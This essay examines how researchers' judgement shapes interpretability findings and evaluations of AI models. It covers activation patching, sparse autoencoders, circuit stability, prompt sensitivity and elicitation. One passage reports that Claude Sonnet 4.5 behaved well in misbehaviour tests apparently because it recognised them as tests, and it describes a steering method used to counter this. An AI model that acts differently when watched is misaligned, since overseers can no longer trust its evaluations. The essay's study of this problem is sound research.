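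The measured effect of the patch also depends on the metric. If the two answers are the only plausible ones, leads of 3.0, −1.0 and 1.4 correspond to probabilities of 95%, 27% and 80% for the right answer. Measured by probability, the same patch restores 78% of the difference instead of 60%. If the researcher only counts whether the model gives the right answer, the patch restores all of the difference.

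Finally, researchers have to decide how large an effect a component must have to count as part of the circuit. If four components have effects of 0.6, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 gives a circuit of two components and a threshold of 0.04 gives a circuit of all four.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on such choices and showed that changing the metric or the corruption method could lead to very different conclusions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, wrote down advice from their own experience. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) gives ten steps for checking another team's patching study, such as repeating some of the patches and trying other metrics, corruptions and seeds. It also proposes an online platform where researchers could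 criticise and improve such guides.

Following these written rules still takes judgement. For example, one step is to confirm that the patched components match the causal claim. A beginner who reads this knows what to check but may not be able to tell whether the match is good enough.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units to study. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The directions are called features, and the list is called the dictionary. Training minimises

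loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where x is the original activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and λ sets how strongly the penalty pushes it to use few features at once.

People choose both λ and the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. About 35 to 44 features were active at a time.

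Leask and colleagues give an example of why these choices matter. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, although the network has no unit for "blue square".

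Naming a feature also takes judgement. Researchers usually read the passages that activate it most strongly and write a description, or ask a language model for one. But a feature that responds most strongly to passages about Einstein may also respond, though more weakly, to many other things. Makelov and colleagues cite a study in which naming single neurons from their strongest examples gave conflicting descriptions on different datasets.

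### How researchers learn to choose

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and co-wrote both guides to activation patching. In 2025 he described research taste as including not only picking a problem but also deciding which odd results to pursue, whether an experiment will settle a question, and whether an explanation is too neat. He thinks people mostly learn this judgement, though talent matters too.

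Nanda describes taste as largely a trained intuition combined with a conceptual framework. The intuition is a quick sense that an idea is promising or that a result looks like an accident, and it improves through examples, much as a network does. The framework is explicit knowledge, such as how transformers work and what each technique can establish, that lets a researcher check an intuition and sometimes explain it. He also counts a sense of what the field needs and enough conviction to continue after setbacks as part of taste.

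People learn faster when they find out sooner whether they were right. An experiment may give an answer within hours, but it may take months or years to learn whether a project was a good choice, so even a busy researcher sees few such choices play out. Nanda therefore advises people to write down predictions, guess a mentor's answer before asking, and work out why they were wrong. He warns that researchers usually become confident well before their intuitions become accurate.

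This warning is an experienced practitioner's opinion, not a measurement, but it is plausible. Interpretability adds its own difficulty because its quick feedback can mislead. A patch that changes the output as predicted looks like success within minutes, but another team may need a year to show that the explanation was wrong.

### A direction that only seems to carry information

Makelov and colleagues found a way in which patching a single direction can give the expected result for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. Given an input x, its three hidden units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is

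0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x

The third unit does all the work. The first cannot affect the output. The second could, but it is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. For an input of 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and by nothing in the second. Patching from the second run into the first along the mixed direction splits that difference evenly and adds 2 to both units. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the network's normal output for an input of 5, so the mixed direction seems to carry the input, even though neither of the units in it affects the output when the network runs normally.

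The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. An earlier study had described a circuit for completing sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to", where the answer is "Mary". Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that represents which name comes first. They adjusted a direction until patching along it changed the output in the desired way. They did this both in a layer that the circuit hardly uses and in the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the right name's lead each patch removed. A figure above 100% means that the wrong name led on average.

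| What they patched | In the layer the circuit hardly uses | In the running total |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the running total, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction carries the information. In the little-used layer, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect. Replacing the whole layer's activations slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. The search had found a direction that changed the answer by activating a path the model does not normally use.

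Such directions are easy to find because there are so many. The layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the output. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones, the search even found a direction with a stronger effect.

This may also explain why other researchers had earlier been able to change a model's answer to a factual question by editing layers that did not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit can work by activating an unused path, so researchers can't tell from a successful edit where the model stores the fact.

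They do not conclude that researchers should stop patching directions, since one of their two searches succeeded. Their comparisons turn a hidden assumption into a check that others can run. The check is easiest where someone can calculate which directions are disconnected. Nobody could do this exactly in the running total, so they relied on the earlier study's account of which attention heads mattered.

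### Features that depend on the autoencoder

Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find a network's real units. If they do, a large enough dictionary should contain a complete list of indivisible features.

For the first test, they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If adding a feature helped the smaller autoencoder reconstruct the activations, the feature carried information that autoencoder had lacked, and if reconstruction got worse, the feature duplicated something already there. They counted a feature as missing from the smaller autoencoder if its similarity to every feature there was below 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

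Leask and colleagues found that 657 (43%) of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", were missing from a smaller autoencoder with 768 features. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, put the share at about a third. When Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same size, only 6% of features had no match, so most of the difference comes from size. The exact share still depends on judgement, because they chose the matching threshold of 0.7 after exploring the data and used 0.4 for a different model.

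For the second test, they trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large autoencoder, to see whether those features had simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A feature for rugby included parts for sports, Ireland and words that start with R. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the features, so the breakdown is incomplete.

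A smaller dictionary misses features, while a larger one contains features that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, reports that automatic scores of how interpretable an autoencoder's features are do not separate trained transformers from ones with random weights. A random transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. An autoencoder may therefore find a feature that responds neatly to a particular word, even though the network does not use that feature.

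A high score alone is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned, though features from trained networks may still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues mention a similar case in computer vision, where a popular method for highlighting the important pixels in an image gave results that did not depend on whether the network had been trained. A random network is an easy control to run, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the idea by comparing autoencoders with random baselines.

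### Circuits that change with the data

Researchers now often find circuits with software that scores every connection in a network, averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the important connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much the resulting circuits vary. They used three language models and three simple tasks, including the one with Mary and John. They made 100 new sets from each set of prompts by drawing prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit using each new set.

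Overlap here means the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.561, at which two circuits with 20 connections each would share only about 14. Circuits from newly generated prompts overlapped more, at 0.790. The first average may be lower partly because drawing with repeats leaves out about a third of the original prompts.

Changing the settings of the search could matter much more. In one task, the model must complete a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. One group of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10, with only three in common. The two matched the full model about equally well, each giving a different answer on about a fifth of the prompts. In the task with two names, the overlap fell as low as 0.071. That figure is less informative because neither circuit explained much,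 with both disagreeing with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

Part of the variation between circuits comes from the network itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated a connection's effect exactly, it varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. But averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean, so this variation alone is unlikely to explain such different circuits. Most circuit searches also use faster approximations, which are noisier. They then use the scores to select which connections to keep, so a small change in a score can add or remove a connection.

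Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled sets of prompts. This would turn part of a private judgement into a number that anyone can check. But the measure treats every connection as equally important, so it could hide a stable core whose surrounding connections vary. The tests also covered only one family of search methods.

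More data may not identify a single circuit, because several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour. Two teams that find different circuits could then each blame the other's settings, which is a version of the experimenter's regress. They could escape it by reporting how their circuits change across settings, which would show whether they disagree at all.

### Validation is not identification

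In a May 2026 paper, Lin and Liu argue that these problems all arise because researchers make causal claims without stating their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold before an experimental effect supports a particular causal claim. Researchers often report that an intervention had the expected effect, which Lin and Liu call validation. Identification also requires a reason to think that the proposed mechanism produced the effect. The misleading direction in GPT-2 Small passed validation by removing almost half of the right name's lead, but it failed identification.

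| Method | What researchers report | What they must also assume |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The output changes as predicted | The patch does not activate a path the network normally leaves unused |
| Sparse autoencoder | Strengthening a feature changes the model's behaviour | The feature is a real unit, not one of many possible ways to divide the activations |
| Searching for parts that match a simple program | The parts and the program's variables have matching effects | The search did not create the match |
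| Removing neurons thought to hold a concept | The behaviour changes, or does not | The network does not also hold the concept elsewhere |

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to find out how often researchers state such assumptions. None had a dedicated section on them, though six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five papers treated a validation measure as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three partly did so. The two that separated them, including the one by Makelov and colleagues, were studies of how the methods fail.

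Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts do not show how common the omission is across the field. Two people then independently coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section on assumptions. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract seldom shows whether the paper has such a section, so the second result adds little to the first.

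The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same answer 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu reply that the low agreement supports their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code. That is possible, but unclear coding rules would produce the same disagreement.

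The case for disclosure depends more on the examples of failed explanations than on these counts. Lin and Liu propose that a paper state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, what kind of evidence supports it. In the main text, researchers would list their assumptions with reasons for believing them, test at least one, and explain what would change if they were false. For the circuit in GPT-2 Small, they would list the assumptions that the circuit contains every path that matters and that patching does not activate other paths.

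They borrow the practice from economics, where researchers who claim that a policy caused an effect are expected to say what must be true for the claim to hold. This gives critics something definite to test, though it has not ended disputes between economists.

Disclosure works best for assumptions that researchers make knowingly, and would help less with those nobody has noticed. Few people would have thought to write that a patch might activate an unused path before someone showed that it could. Once an assumption is known, it can go on a standard list for later researchers to check, and Lin and Liu provide templates for this. They recognise that authors might fill in disclosure sections mechanically, and want reviewers to look for real tests.

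### Definitions, statistics and philosophy

Formal definitions can remove some of the ambiguity about what counts as a successful explanation. In a framework called causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a simple program that would produce the behaviour and matches each of its variables to part of the network. The program explains the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part. But someone still has to propose the program, and the search for matching parts can go wrong. Makelov and colleagues found their misleading direction with a search method from this line of work.

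Statistical tests such as resampling address a different weakness by showing whether a circuit would hold up on a new set of prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might eventually report a range of likely circuits instead of one. Neither practice can show that the whole range depends on a false assumption, because a search that reliably activates an unused path would still give stable results.

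Some of the confusion may come from assuming that every network has one true division into parts, an idea that Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) challenge in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Biologists choose whether to study cells, organs or ecosystems according to what they want to explain, without asking which is the real level. Similarly, one division of a network might be best for controlling its output and another for detecting deception. On this view, it is not a failure that autoencoders of different sizes give different features.

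This addresses part of what Leask and colleagues found, but it does not help with random networks. Even if several divisions are legitimate, researchers need a way to reject bad ones. Williams and colleagues propose judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

Williams and colleagues' best evidence that philosophy can help is a dispute about whether language models have beliefs. Researchers had trained probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones, and one team described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that the probes generalised poorly, and argued that information counts as a belief only if the model uses it. In response, other researchers built better datasets and intervened on the activations to test whether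 the model did use the information. Williams and colleagues accept that interpretability researchers can do such conceptual thinking themselves, but say that training in philosophy makes it easier.

Learning mechanics could in principle give interpretability firmer foundations, because researchers could check their findings against a theory that predicted which features a network learns. No such theory exists for language models, so for now interpretability researchers have to develop their own tests.

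### Judging methods by practical tasks

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today in place of the problems they expect later. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

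In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains the change partly by his team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which they worked on for most of 2024. In the first half of the year they tried to improve technical scores, including how well the features reconstructed a model's activations, and he feels he learned little. They made more progress once they asked what the autoencoders were useful for. Autoencoders did well when researchers did not know what was happening in a model and needed ideas, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

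His other example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in tests of misbehaviour, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on prompts describing a test with those on prompts describing a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, so they could try to measure its behaviour again. The method was very simple and did not require a full account of the network.

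Practical tasks give interpretability researchers something like the test loss that people training networks have. A team can find out within weeks that a method is worse than a simple alternative, and Nanda thinks such quick feedback trains good judgement. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become a convert to probes because they are simple and work.

But success on a task is also a form of validation. The misleading direction in GPT-2 Small would be a reasonable tool for someone who only wanted to change the model's answer, though it doesn't explain how the model normally answers. The Anthropic example also depends on a correct explanation, because if subtracting the difference changed something besides the model's recognition of tests, the model's behaviour afterwards would be a poor guide to how it treats real users. Researchers would have to check for such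 side effects, for instance by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size.

Researchers also have to choose the proxy task, and it may turn out to have little to do with the later problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, calls the new approach "quietly broken". It describes the older work as a bet that understanding networks will pay off in ways nobody can specify beforehand. If that is right, judging research by tasks chosen today could undervalue the most useful discoveries. But this defence can justify almost any line of research, however long it goes without results.

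### The case for exploring first

In a young field, researchers may not know enough to state their assumptions properly. Lin and Liu answer the objection that formal disclosure is premature by saying that they ask authors only for assumptions their experiments already need. That is reasonable for a finished claim, but it would burden someone who is still trying to find out what there is to explain. Williams and colleagues point out that the search for a mechanism typically begins with describing a phenomenon, including cases where a model behaves unexpectedly or fails.

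The circuit in GPT-2 Small is good evidence for letting researchers explore. Its discoverers did not list their identification assumptions, and Lin and Liu criticise them for it. But the circuit later helped Makelov and colleagues discover one of those assumptions. They used it to decide which layer should not matter, and to find a direction that did carry the information. Without it, they would have had much more trouble showing that the first direction was misleading.

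Nanda's team tries to leave room for this kind of work. Its members still follow their curiosity, for instance by reading records of how Gemini 3 behaved in training. After about two weeks, they aim to stop and look for a task that can test whether they have found anything real. If they can't find one, they try another approach or another problem. The two-week limit is itself a judgement, and some good ideas will need longer, but it makes it harder for researchers to grow more confident for months without testing their ideas.

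The argument for exploration is weaker once other people rely on a finding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. A researcher who follows a false lead may lose a few weeks. But a company that decides a model is safe because a circuit for deception seems inactive needs to know whether the model could deceive by another path, and the researcher's intuition is not enough to rule that out.

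## How evaluators' skill affects claims about what models can do

Most claims about what a model can do come from giving it tasks and counting how many it gets right, not from examining its internals. The score depends on the model and on how the evaluator worded the prompt, which tools the model had, how many attempts it could make and what counted as a right answer. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show what it can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

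### What a failure shows

A success usually shows that a model has an ability, unless it guessed, had seen the answer in training or got help, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, the probability that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so an evaluator who stops there will probably conclude that the model can't do the task. An evaluator needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Such a low success rate can still matter, because someone who can easily check the answers can keep trying until one is right.

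Giving a model more attempts doesn't help if the prompt is confusing or a tool is broken. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator wasn't skilled enough to bring it out, which is another case of the experimenter's regress. As with the Glasgow team's sapphire crystals, most mistakes lower the score, but some raise it, such as using questions whose answers were in the training data.

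Chance also affects any score from a limited number of questions. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. If a second model scores 76% on a different set of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 6.3 points, larger than the 6-point gap itself. Using the same 100 questions for both models reduces this error. If only the second model is right on 12 questions and only the first is right on 6, the standard error falls to about 4.2 points, though this still doesn't settle which model is better. Miller (2024) explains how to do these calculations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and urges researchers to publish them with their scores.

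### Formatting and scoring

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that changed only a prompt's formatting, such as its capital letters, spacing and punctuation, which should make no difference. They tested several language models on 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest gap they report was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

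The prompt format also affected which model looked better. When one of two LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points, switching to a different format put the other model ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so evaluators could not learn one best format to use for every model. Sclar and colleagues advised reporting the range of scores across several formats.

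Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Evaluators often compare the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, or use a program that searches its reply for an exact phrase. Both methods can miss a right answer in an unexpected form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, used a second language model to judge the answers instead. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, which fell to 0.5 points with the judge. In mathematics, a scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as steady as the judge's, so evaluators don't always need a second model.

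A steady average can hide changes on individual questions. When people checked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates. On a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. The template evidently changed many answers, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

Newer models remain sensitive to some changes in how a question is written. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning. Among changes to individual words, such as adding typos or running words together, the most harmful lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by 6.5% on average and GPT-5's by 9.3%. Rewording the question lowered Claude's scores by only 0.4% but GPT-5's by 5.7%. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

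These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the variation may be chance, and picking the most harmful of several changes exaggerates the typical effect. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Their results on rewording mostly agree with those of Hua and colleagues, because five of the six open-weight models lost little or nothing on average.

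### Testing advice about prompts

People pass on tips about prompting much as engineers pass on tricks for training. They recommend being polite, threatening the model, offering it money, telling it that it is an expert, or asking it to think step by step. Researchers have now tested each of these tips. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) separates prompt engineering, which looks for a prompt that works in one situation, from prompt science, which makes claims about prompts that experiments could refute.

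*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested how politeness in prompts affects GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, asking 198 doctoral-level science questions 100 times each per prompt. GPT-4o's overall accuracy did not differ significantly between "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". But the model got one question right 61 percentage points more often with "please", and another 63 points more often with the order. Although these were the most extreme cases, chance alone would rarely produce gaps much above 20 points. Nobody knows why the wording mattered so much on those questions, so a user can't tell in advance which wording will help.

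The same answers also gave very different scores depending on what counted as a pass. GPT-4o passed 47% of the questions when a pass required correct answers in most of the 100 attempts, 36% when it required at least 90, and 30% when it required all 100. Telling the model how to format its answer raised the strictest score by 8.6 points but made no clear difference to the most lenient one. The instruction may have made the model more consistent without increasing the number of questions it could answer. Meincke and colleagues are too harsh when they remark that, on the strictest standard, GPT-4o did not clearly beat the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row.

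Rude prompts briefly seemed to improve a model's accuracy. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test in February 2026 and averaged ten runs, the figures were 82.6% and 82.2%. For a longer paper with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) also tested 570 questions on 57 subjects and added flattery and threats. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

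| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered the scores of three models and slightly raised that of the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash. That gain was statistically significant but amounts to only seven or eight questions out of 570. The significance test compared repeated runs on the same questions, so it shows that the gain would probably recur on those questions, not that it would appear on others. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), a separate test of three other models, found that very rude prompts generally did slightly worse than neutral or very polite ones, and that the differences shrank when results were combined across subjects.

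Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Promising payment for each right answer had no detectable effect. However, the models already averaged at least 90% on four of the tasks, so a reward could have helped noticeably only on the other four.

Telling a model that it is an expert has mixed effects. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the instruction helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. But when they told Gemma-2-27B that it was an expert in a very narrow field, it did worse on 22% of tasks and better on only half as many. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could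 lower accuracy by almost 30 points. This is the drop for the worst of several names or colours, but it is far too large to be chance. For open-ended questions, *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that answers showed more expertise but were less clear when the model was given an expert role, so whether the role helps depends on what the user wants.

Asking a model to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, has the best support. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed over 100 papers and tested 14 models. The instruction helped substantially with mathematics and other symbolic problems. It made almost no difference on MMLU, the exam-style test, unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

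### A baseline that already contains the effect

The measured benefit of step-by-step prompting also depends on the baseline evaluators choose. They usually ask the model for the answer alone, but many models write out their reasoning anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared this baseline with one that left no room for reasoning. For the second, they wrote the opening words of the reply themselves and stopped the model at most 16 tokens later.

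Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model from Alibaba, answered competition mathematics questions with its built-in reasoning mode off. Step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to give only the answer. When asked for the answer alone, the model still wrote a long reply to 79% of the questions. If it was already reasoning in those replies, step-by-step prompting could help only with the other 21%. The expected gain would then be about 3.4 points (0.21 × 16.0), close to the measured 2.7.

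Among 29 open-weight models, changing the baseline reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. It also reversed the effect of showing the models five questions with their answers, which lowered accuracy in grade-school mathematics by an average of 5.7 points when answers were requested but raised it by 2.9 points when they were forced. The examples had taught the models to give short answers, so the models nearly stopped reasoning unless prompted to.

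Ariel and colleagues checked 20 published comparisons and found that only four had limited the direct answer. Both baselines are valid. Comparing with the requested answer measures what a user would gain by adding the instruction, while comparing with the forced answer measures how much the written reasoning contributes. Their correction for long replies turns part of an evaluator's judgement into a simple formula, but it failed on a test whose answers are often long names, because a long reply there was no sign of reasoning.

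### The dispute over emergent abilities

An evaluator's choice of metric can also determine whether progress looks sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights, when accuracy jumped.

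In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. If that chance rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. An evaluator who gives no credit for partly correct answers will see almost no correct answers at first and then a sudden jump. According to Quanta Magazine, the three researchers found that the number of correct digits rose gradually as models got larger.

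Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete, since jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that smooth metrics can mislead too. One of them, the Brier score, sums the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to each option, so lower is better. On four-option questions whose right answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though it knows no more about the questions than the first. A metric like this could show steady progress before a model has learned to tell right answers from wrong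 ones.

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adds that a few tasks, including a form of arithmetic and some translation, still show jumps under the metrics that were supposed to remove them. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues counted emergent abilities. They required the gap between the best and worst scores to be over 100 times the median difference, a threshold few tasks could meet.

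Chance in training explains some of the remaining jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the task and one that mostly failed, and this split remained under a smooth metric. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

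They could not afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they erased and retrained part of a language model with half a billion weights, using 80 random seeds. On MMLU, the results again split into two groups. Models in the lower group scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format, so their scores are a poor measure of their knowledge. A jump in MMLU scores can therefore come from a model learning to answer in the required format.

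Better prompting can also produce a jump. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. The report adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. Some prediction is already possible. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites 2025 work in which smooth metrics made results on five common tests over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the computation.

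The jump in whole correct answers is real even when the number of correct digits rises gradually, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for one with eight right digits out of ten. Counting correct digits is more useful for forecasting, but whole answers are the better measure when deciding whether to rely on the model.

### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

Models now often work on a task for hours, running programs and checking the results, so the amount of computation an evaluator allows can matter as much as the prompt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured the effect of computation at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than most published tests allow, and let each model submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

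| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The flat result for software engineering is less surprising given that the usual limit was already high. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A test with a small fixed budget could therefore understate how fast models are improving.

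Letting models submit repeated answers helped on every test where McFadyen and colleagues measured its effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. A programmer whose code must pass automatic tests gets such feedback, but someone asking a factual question usually doesn't. On most tests, the researchers also gave full credit if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Scores fell on most tests when they counted only the first or last answer. Giving credit for any right answer measures what a model can reach, but a user's results would be closer to the stricter scores.

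Results also depend on the software around a model, which evaluators call the scaffold. It gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and controls what it sees next. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that if two teams each test a different model with their own best scaffold, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models. *Frontier Lag* reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found much larger differences between elicitation methods than between model versions on certain tasks.

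### Writing down how a test was done

These findings have led evaluators to state choices they used to make by habit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores against computation instead of a single number, describing the rules for attempts and feedback, and comparing models only at equal budgets. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, asks researchers to publish the exact prompt, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, the order of the questions, the number of prompt versions, and how they combined the results.

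Evaluation bodies have also become more careful about what their scores mean. METR, for example, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. This is sensible, because better elicitation might raise the scores. But a lower bound doesn't show how much higher the true figure could be, and evaluators have no agreed way to show that they have tried hard enough to elicit a model's abilities.

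*EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes two ways of repeating a test. Running the same prompt again shows whether the result is reproducible. Changing the wording, the order of answers or the examples shows whether the result depends on one evaluator's choices. The advice about rudeness might have spread further if Dobariya and Kumar had not repeated their own test. Only tests with other models and other researchers' prompts showed how little of the advice applied generally.

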